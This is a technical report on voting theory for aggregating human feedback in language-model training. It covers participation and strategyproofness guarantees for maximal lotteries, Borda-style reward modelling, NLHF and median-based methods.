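Joining can still leave a rater worse off. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives the general formula for this cycle. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of raters with the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and each is below one half, the maximal lottery gives a probability 1 − 2s₃, b probability 1 − 2s₁ and c probability 1 − 2s₂. With two raters of each kind, each response gets probability 1/3. If a seventh rater joins with the ranking a, b, c, the probabilities become 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. Her favourite rises from 33% to 43%, but so does her last choice, and b drops to 14%. If she likes b nearly as much as a, she would have done better to abstain. Maximal lotteries therefore fail strong SD-participation even with three responses.

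### Why no other lottery is better for everyone

The guarantees of maximal lotteries come from writing the total margin g(p, q) as a sum of one term per rater. Rater i's term, φᵢ(p, q), is the probability that she prefers a draw from p to a draw from q, minus the probability of the reverse. This is her net gain from p over q.

A rater's net gain always agrees with stochastic dominance when one lottery dominates the other. Suppose q strictly dominates p for her. Give each response a score, equal to its chance of beating a draw from ½p + ½q in her ranking minus its chance of losing to it. Among the responses that either lottery can produce, those she ranks higher have strictly higher scores, so q has a higher expected score than p. The difference between the expected scores is

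φ(q, ½p + ½q) − φ(p, ½p + ½q) = ½φ(q, p) − ½φ(p, q) = φ(q, p),

so her net gain from q over p is positive.

It follows that a maximal lottery p is SD-efficient. If some lottery q were at least as good as p for every rater and strictly better for one, no rater's net gain from q over p would be negative, and at least one rater's would be positive. Then g(q, p) would be positive, so p would not be maximal.

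This argument also holds when ballots contain ties. For the previous section's four ballots with ties, every maximal lottery puts probability only on a and b, both before and after raters 1 and 2 leave. If the rule treats a and b alike, it returns ½a + ½b in both cases, so these two raters gain nothing by leaving together, though they could under random serial dictatorship.

### Moulin's theorem in twelve ballots

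Because of Moulin's theorem, a rule that always elects Condorcet winners needs chance to avoid the no-show paradox when there are four or more responses. Moulin's proof used 25 raters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found a proof that needs only 12 and is short enough to check by hand. It starts with ten raters:

| Number of raters | Ranking |
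|---|---|
| 3 | b, d, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | a, b, d, c |
| 2 | d, c, a, b |

Suppose a deterministic rule always elects Condorcet winners and no rater gains by leaving. Swapping a with d and b with c produces the same ten ballots, so we only need to consider the case where a or b wins.

1. Two raters join with the ranking a, b, c, d. Neither may end up worse off, so the winner is still a or b.
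2. If the winner is a, let two of the raters with b, d, c, a leave. They rank a last, so any change would reward them for leaving, and a must still win. Now a rater with a, c, d, b joins, and a must win again. But c beats each of the other responses by six votes to five.
3. If the winner is b, let both raters with d, c, a, b leave. They rank b last, so b still wins. Then let two of the raters with c, a, b, d leave, after which the winner must be b or d.
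   - If it is b, a rater with b, a, d, c joins and b must still win, but a now beats every other response.
   - If it is d, let one rater with a, b, c, d leave and three with d, c, b, a join. The winner must still be d, but b now beats every other response.

Every case ends in a contradiction. To cover more than four responses, one can add the extra ones at the bottom of every ballot.

Brandt and colleagues found the proof with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. There are 24ⁿ possible profiles of n raters over four responses, too many to search, so they first looked only at rules that use majority margins. Even then, the formula for 15 raters had 50 million variables and 2 billion clauses, and the solver took 50 minutes. They used patterns in the solver's early proofs to find a proof that covers all rules.

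For four responses and up to 11 raters, the solver found a rule that avoids the paradox, so the bound of 12 is exact. The rule is a table with 1,204,215 entries and no known simpler description. In 99.8% of entries it agrees with the maximin rule, which picks a response whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. The maximin rule allows the paradox with as few as seven raters, however ties are broken.

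### Why leaving together does not pay

Maximal lotteries meet the group standard from the first section, that the members' net gains from taking part sum to at least zero. Brandl and colleagues call it welfare participation, and their proof takes a few lines. Let S be the group that might leave and R the remaining raters. Let p be the maximal lottery when everyone takes part and p′ the one when only R does. Write g_S and g_R for the margins within each group. Then

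g_S(p, p′) = g(p, p′) − g_R(p, p′) = g(p, p′) + g_R(p′, p) ≥ 0.

The first step subtracts the remaining raters' margin from the total margin, and the second holds because swapping two lotteries reverses the sign of a margin. In the final sum, g(p, p′) is at least zero because p is maximal for the full group of raters, and g_R(p′, p) is at least zero because p′ is maximal for R. The argument works for a group of any size and for any way of choosing among several maximal lotteries.

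If every member of the group got a strictly dominating lottery by leaving, each would have a negative net gain from taking part. The sum of their net gains would then be negative, which the proof rules out. So at least one member of every group does not get a strictly dominating lottery by leaving. For a lone rater, the sum is her own net gain, so a draw from the lottery with her vote is at least as likely to beat a draw from the lottery without it as to lose to it. In the seven-rater example, the two chances are equal.

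Welfare participation gives each preference the same weight, however strong it is. A group could therefore pass the test when one member loses something she cares about deeply and two others gain something trivial. The conclusion that the members can't all gain in the sense of stochastic dominance doesn't depend on adding up preferences this way.

Welfare participation also comes close to singling out maximal lotteries. Brandl and colleagues proved that it does so when combined with two other conditions: the rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, and copying the whole electorate any number of times never changes the lottery. Some further condition is necessary because a rule that ignores the ballots also satisfies welfare participation. To see why the two are enough, suppose a rule with all three properties returned a lottery p that was not maximal. Some response x would then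 beat p by an expected margin c above zero. Copying the electorate k times would leave p unchanged. Suppose a group then joins, made up of one exact opposite for every rater in the copied electorate and one extra rater who ranks x first. The opposites cancel all the earlier margins, so the extra rater makes x the Condorcet winner and the rule must pick it. The change from p to x lowers the opposites' total welfare by kc and raises the extra rater's by at most 1. If k is large enough, the group is worse off for joining, which contradicts welfare participation.

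Maximal lotteries are not the only rule that meets the weaker guarantee that no group of raters can all gain by leaving. The rule that returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and the uniform lottery otherwise also meets it, although it sometimes picks dominated responses.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, characterize maximal lotteries in another way, by two consistency conditions. Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Composition-consistency concerns how a rule treats near-copies of a response. Under maximal lotteries, adding a copy of a response only splits that response's probability and leaves the rest unchanged. This is useful for language models, which can produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings.

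### How far the guarantee can go

Moulin's theorem doesn't apply to maximal lotteries because a rater can find two lotteries incomparable, which never happens with two single responses she ranks strictly. The strong grade of participation, unlike the plain grade, rules out cases where a rater's leaving produces a lottery incomparable with the original. Under the strong grade, the twelve-rater proof also works for lotteries if "wins" is replaced with "has positive probability". For example, when a rater leaves, the probability of her last choice can't fall, so if that response was possible before she left, it still is.

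Therefore, with four or more responses and twelve or more raters, no randomized rule can both always elect Condorcet winners and satisfy strong SD-participation, so a developer has to choose between them. With four responses and at most eleven raters, the table that the solver found achieves both.

### Training a policy that nothing beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) introduced a method, NLHF, in which developers fit a preference model instead of giving each response a single score. The model takes two responses and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer the first. Developers then look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

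Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that this policy is a maximal lottery. With n raters and an accurate preference model, policy p beats policy q with probability

P(p ≻ q) = ½ + g(p, q)/(2n).

Dividing every margin by the same number and adding a half does not change which strategies are optimal. An indifferent rater counts half for each side, which matches the average result if she picks at random. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes the same equivalence.

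Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using simulated raters with favourite colours. Each dataset had 2,048 comparisons. In one population, two fifths of raters ranked red over green over blue, and three fifths ranked blue over red over green. The model trained to approximate a maximal lottery almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite, while the RLHF model almost always answered red. In another population, where majority preferences formed a cycle, the maximal lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time, and the RLHF model settled on green.

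The experiment shows that training can find the right probabilities for three known words. The training used vote shares taken directly from the data instead of a learned preference model, with no penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that a single Condorcet winner is unlikely with open-ended text. They argue that a model only needs to stay within the Smith set, the smallest set of responses that each beat every response outside it.

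Pásztor and colleagues tested NLHF on ordinary text with a model of half a billion parameters. A preference model fitted to human judgments favoured the NLHF-trained model's responses over those of an RLHF-trained version in 60.7% of comparisons. They tried weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for the penalty on drifting from the reference policy, and the smallest worked best. They still object that NLHF gives random answers when preferences form a cycle, which may not suit uses that need a consistent answer.

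### What the penalty does to the guarantee

NLHF in practice normally includes such a penalty, according to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026). For a single prompt, write D(p) for the divergence KL(p ‖ π₀) of a policy p from the reference policy. The payoff becomes

V(p, q) = g(p, q)/n − β · D(p) + β · D(q).

Published versions of this game use win rates instead of average margins. Win rates change half as fast, so β here is twice the penalty weight in those versions. Munos and colleagues proved that the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy p and V(p, q) is at least zero for every q.

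The penalized policy is usually not a maximal lottery, so it needs a new participation proof. The derivation below is original to this report. As before, p is the equilibrium with all raters and p′ is the equilibrium without the group S.

Suppose first that the developer adds up the margins, using g in place of g/n, and keeps β fixed when raters leave. The equilibrium conditions then give

g(p, p′) ≥ β · (D(p) − D(p′)) and g_R(p′, p) ≥ β · (D(p′) − D(p)).

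The left-hand sides add up to g_S(p, p′) and the right-hand sides cancel, so the leavers' total net gain from taking part is still at least zero. The penalty has the same effect as an extra voter who never leaves.

But NLHF uses average margins. Clearing the fractions multiplies the right-hand sides by n and by n − |S|, where |S| is the number of leavers, so they no longer cancel:

g_S(p, p′) ≥ |S| · β · (D(p) − D(p′)).

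This lower bound is negative if the group's participation brings the policy closer to the reference policy, and the group can then lose by joining. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each 50%, and β = 1. A single rater who prefers *a* makes the average margin 1, and the policy chooses *a* with probability 73%. Three more raters then join, two who prefer *a* and one who prefers *b*. The average margin falls to ½, and the probability of *a* falls to 62%. The two who prefer *a* lose 0.11 each and the third gains 0.11, so the group loses 0.11 in total. If the margins were summed instead, the probability of *a* would rise to 88%. Even with averages, the three would not all want to leave, because the one who prefers *b* is better off.

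A developer can restore the guarantee by dividing the margins by a fixed number, such as the original number of raters, instead of the current number. The possible loss is also small when the penalty is weak. The weight of 0.001 that worked best for Pásztor and colleagues corresponds to β = 0.002. If taking part reduced the divergence by 10, the leavers would lose at most 0.02 each on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

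Sparse data is a more basic problem because the participation proof doesn't cover it, even without a penalty. The proofs assume that every rater ranks every response, so all margins have the same divisor. In real datasets, some pairs have many more comparisons than others, and a preference model estimates the share of votes within each pair, so the margins have different divisors.

### When the mix of raters changes

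A maximal lottery can also depend heavily on which groups the raters come from. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this on leaderboards, where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The lottery there picks a model rather than a response, but the mathematics is the same.

One example has three models and two language groups. English speakers prefer model 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, each by an average margin of 0.6. Spanish speakers differ only in preferring 3 to 1, by the same margin, which makes their preferences a cycle. If English speakers are 51% of the pool, model 1 beats both of the others and gets all the probability. If they are 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1 and the lottery gives each about 49.5%, so a two-point change in the mix of raters roughly halves model 1's probability.

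The main data came from LMArena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts. Khalaf and colleagues used 37,109 votes on 23 models from April to July 2025, grouped by the language of the prompt. Of these votes, 26,172 were on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese. They also used HUMAINE, a dataset of 174,000 votes that records voters' backgrounds. They kept 15 of its models and grouped the voters by ethnicity.

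On LMArena, the maximal lottery put all its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages. To measure disagreement about a pair of models, Khalaf and colleagues drew two language groups at random, weighted by each group's votes on that pair, and checked how often the groups' majorities differed. For the five most disputed pairs, they differed 42% to 47% of the time, which is close to the maximum possible rate of 50%, but these rates are based on few votes. The most disputed pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, had 54 English votes on one side and 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese votes on the other. Because this pair had the highest rate of 253 possible pairs, some of the disagreement is probably due to chance.

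Khalaf and colleagues propose the robust lottery, which allows the mix of groups to shift by up to a share ρ of the votes and picks the lottery whose worst result, over all such shifts and all opponents, is best. With ρ = 0 this is the ordinary maximal lottery, and with ρ = 1 it protects every group separately. On LMArena, setting ρ = 1 spread the weight over four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4). On votes held back for testing, raising ρ increased the win rate in the worst-off group and modestly lowered it in the best-off groups. The lottery also became more reliable, as the gap between its win rates on the training votes and the held-back votes shrank from about 6 percentage points to about 2.

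Khalaf and colleagues don't examine participation, but a small example shows that robust lotteries can violate welfare participation. Suppose one group has a single rater who prefers a and another has a single rater who prefers b. With ρ = 1, the robust lottery gives each response probability 1/2. Now three raters join the first group, two who prefer a and one who prefers b. That group's average margin for a falls from 1 to 1/2, and the probability of a falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the newcomers favour a by two to one. Their total net gain is −1/6. The rule protects groups according to how united they are, so raters who bring some disagreement into a unanimous group reduce that group's protection.

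## Can a rule that rewards taking part also reward honesty?

Random dictatorship rewards both taking part and honesty, as long as no rater ranks two responses equal. Other rules can reward a rater for voting but reward her more for lying. One example is Borda's rule, under which a ballot never hurts the rater who casts it. With three responses, the rule gives each response two points for every first place and one for every second place, then picks at random, with equal chances, among those with the most points.

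Suppose two raters rank the responses a, b, c and a third ranks them b, a, c, so a wins by five points to four. A fourth rater also prefers b, then a, then c. If she votes honestly, a and b tie at six points, and b's chance of winning rises from zero to 1/2. If she reports b, c, a instead, b wins by six points to five. But if the other three raters also put their favorite's main rival last, all three responses tie at four points, and c wins a third of the time, although all four raters like it least.

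A rule can also reward honesty but punish voting. Suppose a rule uses random dictatorship when the number of raters is even and picks uniformly among three responses when it is odd. Lying never helps, because a lie doesn't change the number of raters. But if two raters favour a and a third rater who also favours a joins, the probability that the rule picks a falls from 1 to 1/3.

Maximal lotteries protect groups that take part, but they fail even the plain grade of strategyproofness. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, two raters rank the responses a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. The maximal lottery is 3/5 a, 1/5 b and 1/5 c. If one of the raters who prefers b, c, a reports c, a, b instead, the lottery becomes 1/5 a, 1/5 b and 3/5 c. Her lie moves two fifths of the probability from her last choice to her second and leaves her favourite's probability unchanged,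 so she is better off under any utilities that fit her true ranking.

### Gibbard's theorem

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) identifies every rule on strict rankings that meets the strong grade, under which lying never raises a rater's expected utility for any utility function compatible with their ranking. Each is a lottery over simpler rules in which either only one rater's ballot counts or only two fixed responses can win. For example, a rule could draw two responses at random and hold a majority vote between them. No rater gains by lying about the pair, but every rater may prefer a third response to the winner.

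In the proof, a rater swaps two neighbouring responses on her ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, the swap can only move probability between those two. Otherwise it would change the total probability of the responses above some point in her ranking, and one of the two ballots would be a profitable lie for a rater who values everything above that point at nearly one and everything below it at nearly zero. Gibbard shows that the effect of a swap is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on her own ballot and one that depends only on how the other raters rank that pair. The first part leads to the rules that one rater controls, and the second to the rules with a fixed pair.

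Now suppose there are at least three responses and the rule is ex post efficient. The fixed pairs drop out, because all the raters might prefer some third response to both. Only dictatorships remain, each with a fixed probability, and a rule that treats raters alike must make those probabilities equal. That rule is random dictatorship. (Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.)

A second corollary requires a stricter kind of efficiency, based on the raters' actual utilities, and only rules with a single permanent dictator meet it. Suppose two raters have opposite favourites, and each values her favourite at 1, a compromise at 0.6 and her last choice at 0. Random dictatorship gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both would prefer the compromise. SD-efficiency doesn't require choosing the compromise, because raters with the same rankings might value it at only 0.4. Gibbard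 considered all the rules his theorem allows "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

### What ties do to honesty

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) introduced SD-efficiency in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, which studies how to assign objects to people by lot. They proved that no method can combine SD-efficiency with the strong grade of strategyproofness and equal treatment of people with the same preferences. Their setting is a form of voting with many ties. If each complete assignment counts as one option, a person who cares only about her own object is indifferent among all the assignments that give her the same object. With four people and four objects, she sorts 24 options into four tied groups of six.

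In 2016 Brandl and colleagues proved a stronger result for voting. With at least four raters and four responses, and ties allowed on ballots, no rule that treats raters alike and responses alike is both SD-efficient and strategyproof, even in the plain grade of strategyproofness. Random serial dictatorship fails only SD-efficiency, maximal lotteries fail only strategyproofness, and a fixed order of dictators fails only equal treatment of raters. Brandl and colleagues left open whether the theorem needs equal treatment of responses.

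They found the proof with an SMT solver, which works like the SAT solver behind the twelve-ballot proof but also handles inequalities between real numbers. They treated the probability of each response in each profile as an unknown, and wrote strategyproofness as inequalities between the probabilities in profiles that differ in one ballot. SD-efficiency depends only on which responses can win, so they wrote it as a list, for each profile, of sets of responses that must not all have positive probability.

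Four raters and four responses were enough, because any rule for larger numbers would also provide one for these. That still leaves 31,640,625 profiles, or 60,865 if those that differ only in names count as one. This was too many, so the search started from a single profile and added only those within four small lies of it:

| Rater | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c | b and d | |
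| 2 | b and d | a and c | |
| 3 | a and d | b | c |
| 4 | b and c | a | d |

Swapping a with b and c with d produces the same four ballots, so a and b must have equal probability, and so must c and d. Every such lottery gives each rater an even chance of a favourite. Putting any probability on c and d only adds a risk that raters 3 and 4 get their last choices, so efficiency requires ½a + ½b. From facts like this one, the solver showed in a few minutes that no set of probabilities satisfies all the inequalities.

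The contradiction used 94 constraints on 47 profiles. Brandl and colleagues translated it into a proof of about 400 lines for Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) later gave a proof that uses 13 profiles and takes less than two pages.

The theorem does not extend to strict rankings, because random dictatorship then meets all of its conditions. Each rater's share of the probability goes to her only favourite, and no other ballot can redirect it. If she has two favourites, the rule must use the other ballots to choose between them efficiently, which can give the other raters a reason to lie.

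Rank Maximal Equal Contribution, which gives each rater's share to whichever of her favourites ranks best across all raters, has this problem. Suppose three raters rank three responses in the order c, a, b, a fourth ranks them b, a, c, and a fifth likes a and b equally and c least. Two raters have b among their favourites and only one has a, so the fifth rater's share goes to b. The result is 60% c and 40% b. Now suppose one of the first three pretends to like a as much as c. Then a ties with b on first places and beats it on second places, so the fifth rater's share goes to a. The liar's own share stays with c, which has the most first places. Her lie therefore replaces a 20% chance of her last choice with a 20% chance of her second.

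A developer can ban ties, which keeps random dictatorship strategyproof. But an indifferent rater may then break her tie in favour of the response that the others like less, so the rule can pick a dominated response.

### Asking for less

Brandt and Lederer show that the plain grade allows many more rules when rankings are strict. These rules give each response a score and choose it with probability proportional to that score. When a rater swaps two neighbouring responses, the score of the one that moves up must not fall, and the score of the one that moves down may change only if the first score also changes. The scores of all other responses must stay the same.

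No lie can then raise the score of the rater's favourite or lower the score of her last choice. If all scores are positive and a lie increases their total, her favourite's probability falls. If the lie decreases the total, her last choice's probability rises. If the total stays the same, the score of the highest-ranked response whose score changed must have fallen. In each case the new lottery doesn't dominate the old one.

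One such rule picks each response with probability proportional to the cube of its number of first places. Suppose that among ten raters, five favour a, four favour b and one favours c. Random dictatorship gives the three responses 50%, 40% and 10%, while the cubed rule gives them 65.8%, 33.7% and 0.5%. The cubed rule has very strong SD-participation because a newcomer raises only her favourite's score, so every other response loses probability in proportion, just as under random dictatorship. The rule is also SD-efficient, because it can pick exactly the same responses as random dictatorship.

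The cubed rule rewards every newcomer, never wastes probability and meets the plain grade of strategyproofness, but that grade does little to discourage lying here. Suppose the rater who favours c ranks b second and a last. If she votes for b instead, a and b each get 50%. This lowers the chance of her first choice by half a percentage point and that of her last choice by almost 16 points. Because the two lotteries are incomparable, the lie doesn't count as manipulation, but she gains from it unless she values b at less than about 3% of the way from a to c. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would only move ten percentage points of probability from c to b.

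The plain grade of honesty also doesn't help a developer who keeps only net counts for each pair. Brandt and Lederer prove that with five or more responses, no pairwise rule that treats responses alike can meet this grade and also be ex post efficient. Pairwise rules can combine SD-efficiency with strong SD-participation, so honesty requires more detailed records than strong SD-participation does.

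Another approach replaces stochastic dominance with the comparison used in the earlier result on compromises, where a rater prefers the lottery that is more likely to give her the better draw. She can then compare any two lotteries, so the plain and strong grades are the same. Brandt and colleagues prove that with three responses, a rule can be both honest and efficient by this measure. Apart from some adjustments for majority ties, their rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws a response uniformly at random. With four or more responses, no rule that treats raters alike and responses alike can be both honest and efficient when there are three, five, or at least seven raters. The proof doesn't cover four or six raters.

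*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) still assumes that raters maximise expected utility, but requires honesty to be optimal only for raters with particular utility functions. One of its rules chooses a response with certainty if all but k raters put it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. Suppose there are 100 raters and k = 10. If 89 favour x, ten favour z and the last ranks y, x, z, the rule chooses x with probability 89%, z with 10% and y with 1%. The last rater could make x certain by putting it first, giving up a 1% chance of her favourite to remove a 10% chance of her last choice. Honesty is best for her only if the utility difference between y and x is at least ten times that between x and z.

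She would also make x certain by not voting, since the 89 raters would then be all but ten of the remaining 99. The rule therefore fails strong SD-participation, and raters who have a reason to lie may have just as much reason not to vote.

Lederer also shows two limits of this approach. With four or more responses, no rule that always elects Condorcet winners is strategyproof for even one utility function per ranking, if the same pattern of utilities applies to every ranking. If raters may be nearly indifferent between their top two responses, no ex post efficient and strategyproof rule can guarantee a response a chance of winning much above its share of first places. The second limit matters for language models because two samples from the same model are often about equally good, which leaves such rules little room to improve on random dictatorship.

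### One rater who steers the policy

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study lying in a model closer to actual training. Each rater values a response as a weighted sum of its measurable features, using her own weights. She labels a fixed set of response pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model, but may label them as if her weights were different.

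Two of the features might be brevity and warmth. Response a scores ½ on both, and response b scores ¾ on brevity and zero on warmth. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth, each with weight 1. A policy that maximizes the raters' total value gives a, which is worth 1 in total against ¾ for b. If the first rater labels as if she disliked warmth, with weight −1, the apparent total for a falls to ½ while b's stays at ¾, so the policy gives b. The value she gets from the response rises from ½ to ¾. A rater can gain from dishonest labels in a similar way under a method that maximizes the value to the worst-off rater.

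In the worst-case example, one rater pushes the policy to a response that is almost worthless to everyone. She slightly prefers that response, so she claims to care intensely about a feature that comes with it but that nobody values. The other raters' weights are small, and she is allowed to report one as large as all of theirs combined. Scaling every rater's weights to the same size would stop this attack.

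However, Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that with k raters, any completely strategyproof method can fall to 1/k of the best achievable average value. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite worth 1, all share a second choice worth almost 1, and value everything else at almost nothing. The shared second choice gives an average of nearly 1, while random dictatorship picks one rater's favourite and gives about 0.01.

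They turn a training method into a voting rule and then apply the classical theorems. This works for policies that always give the same response. For randomized policies, the argument needs a further step, because Gibbard's theorem assumes that raters cannot gain by lying under any utility function compatible with their ranking, while the construction fixes one utility function for each ranking. Lederer's results show that rules outside Gibbard's list can give raters no reason to lie for a restricted set of utilities.

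### Taking the median instead of the mean

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is not exactly strategyproof. It estimates each rater's weights, with a margin of error, from her own comparisons, then takes the median weight across raters for each feature. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the medians those margins allow.

A median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three raters give a feature weights of −2, 1 and 3, the median is 1. If the third rater claims 300 instead of 3, the mean jumps from about 0.7 to almost 100, but the median is still 1. She could move the median only by reporting a weight below 1, which would move it further from the 3 she wants.

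The proof also assumes that the policy can change each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then pushes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, this would be a majority vote on each feature, and no rater could gain by lying. Joining would never hurt a rater either, because adding her weight can't switch the median from the sign she prefers to the opposite one. But real features often conflict, as brevity and thoroughness do, and the proof doesn't cover those cases.

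With finite data, errors in the estimates can flip the sign of a median, so a lie may sometimes pay. Write n for the number of comparisons per rater and d for the number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most a constant times

κ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ is large if her comparisons reveal little about the policies that training could produce. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound if the new ones are as informative as the old.

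If all raters are honest, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable average value has an upper bound with two terms. The first shrinks as the number of raters, k, grows. The second is proportional to k/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. If a developer hires ten times as many raters, each must make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

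The first term also relies on the median being close to the mean in a large group, which is not the case when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3, the mean is −0.6 and the median is 1. The method then promotes a feature that lowers average value, and adding more raters does not fix this. The method resists exaggeration because it does not count how strongly people feel, so it also does not count how serious a minority's honest objection is.

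### Would a rater bother to lie?

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might misreport to promote narratives they favour, but they assume this motive without measuring it. Their results show what a determined liar could gain, but not how many raters want to lie.

Some of the lies above require information a rater rarely has. The fourth voter under Borda's rule has to know that a and b are close. The rater who pretends to dislike warmth has to know that warmth keeps b from winning. A rater who sees a few prompts and never sees the trained model can't plan lies this precise. Exaggeration takes less planning, and it benefits the rater under pooled RLHF when labels are noisy. For example, someone who wants a model to favour one political view can report preferring every answer that leans that way.

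One rater's influence also depends on how the developer trains the policy. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between two styles of answer, split evenly, and the reference policy uses both styles equally. One rater supplied ten of the labels, five for each style. If she instead gives all ten to the first style, it wins 505 comparisons, and the gap between the two styles' fitted scores rises from 0 to 0.02. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the trained policy uses the first style 50.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, it uses it 55% of the time, so five false labels in a thousand move the policy by five percentage points. If only a few raters cover a topic, each has more influence over it.

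The median method gives developers the weakest guarantee when raters see few prompts, because the bound on what a rater can gain by lying is then loose. A loose bound doesn't mean that lying actually pays. Random dictatorship avoids this problem if raters submit full rankings, and it also protects against some coordinated lies. Lederer proves that under a strategyproof rule, raters who share the same preferences can't gain by lying together. This matters because such a group could have far more influence than one rater.

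A rater has a reason to lie strategically only if she cares how the model answers, and the theory of participation also assumes that she cares. A rater who works only for pay has no reason to steer the model, but she can also click at random without losing anything. Strategyproofness gives her no reason to read the responses carefully. Other researchers have designed payments that reward truthful labels, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

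## Does ordinary reward modelling already meet these standards?

Ordinary reward modelling meets two of these standards if every rater compares every pair of responses, the reward model can score each response freely, and the developer trains without a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Under these conditions, the policy picks the response with the highest Borda score. That rule is SD-efficient, and no rater is ever worse off for joining. Real training departs from all three conditions, and each departure breaks at least one of these two guarantees.

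### Why a Bradley-Terry fit counts Borda points

For a single prompt, write P(x ≻ y) for the share of raters who prefer x to y, and B(x) for the sum of these shares over all the other responses y. Dividing B(x) by the number of competitors gives the chance that x beats a randomly drawn one, so B ranks responses by Borda score. The Bradley-Terry fit picks scores r that minimize

L(r) = −Σ P(x ≻ y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)), summed over all ordered pairs.

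The derivative of L with respect to r(x) is the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x ≻ y) over the other responses y. It must be zero at the minimum, so

Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = B(x).

The left side is the expected number of contests x wins under the model, and the fit makes it equal to the actual number. Adding ½ to both sides, as if x also met itself and tied, turns the left side into f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including x. The function f is the same for every response and strictly increasing, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

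According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo had the matching condition in 1929, and several authors rediscovered it before anyone applied it to language models. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduce the proof for RLHF and credit it to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

The fitted model matches the sum of each response's vote shares across its contests, but it can get the individual shares wrong. In the earlier example, three raters rank the responses a, b, c, one ranks them b, a, c and one ranks them c, a, b. The response earlier in the alphabet wins 80% of the votes in each of the three contests. The fitted scores put a 0.97 above b and b 0.97 above c, so the model predicts that a beats b 73% of the time and c 87% of the time. These predictions add up to the correct total of 160%, though each should be 80%. The model gives its highest score to a, the compromise that random dictatorship can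 miss.

The proof assumes that some finite scores minimize the loss. None do if, for instance, every rater ranks the same response first, because raising that response's score always improves the fit. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) describes the usual remedy, a small penalty on the squares of the scores. The penalty adds a multiple of r(x) to the left side of the matching condition. That side still increases with r(x), so the scores still give the Borda ranking.

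### What Borda's rule guarantees

Brandl and colleagues proved in 2015 that choosing uniformly at random among the responses with the highest Borda score is SD-efficient and satisfies strong SD-participation. Both proofs work by counting the points that make up this score. A rater gives each response one point for every response she ranks below it and half a point for every other response she ranks equal to it.

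The rule is efficient. Each rater's points are themselves a compatible utility function, so a lottery that was at least as good as the rule's for every rater and strictly better for one would have a higher expected total of points. No such lottery exists, because the rule only picks responses with the highest total.

To check participation, suppose the responses in a set W share the highest total before a new rater joins. After she joins, only her favorites within W can still have the highest total. A response outside W started with fewer points, so it can win only if she gives it more points than she gives any member of W, which means she prefers it to all of them. Every response that can win after she joins is therefore at least as good for her as every response that could win before.

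This conclusion holds however the rule breaks ties, because neither proof requires tied responses to get equal probability. As the drift penalty shrinks to zero, the RLHF policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses and divides it among them in proportion to the reference policy. Idealized RLHF without a penalty is therefore SD-efficient and never leaves a rater worse off for taking part.

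Brandl and colleagues note that the members of a group can't all gain by leaving together, either. The proof is the same subtraction used for maximal lotteries, with points in place of margins. The rule also needs only the net count for each pair, because a response's total is half the sum of its margins plus a constant shared by all responses.

Borda's rule doesn't give raters a strict incentive to take part, since one more ballot changes nothing when the leader is far ahead, and raters can gain by lying, as the previous section showed. It can also pass over a Condorcet winner. If three raters rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, then a beats each of the others by three votes to two. But b wins under Borda's rule, with seven points to a's six, because nobody ranks b last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and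 they note the standard criticism that it rewards bland answers. Once there are enough responses and raters, any rule that satisfies strong SD-participation must sometimes pass over a Condorcet winner.

### What the drift penalty changes

The calculations in the rest of this section are original to this report, except where the text names a source.

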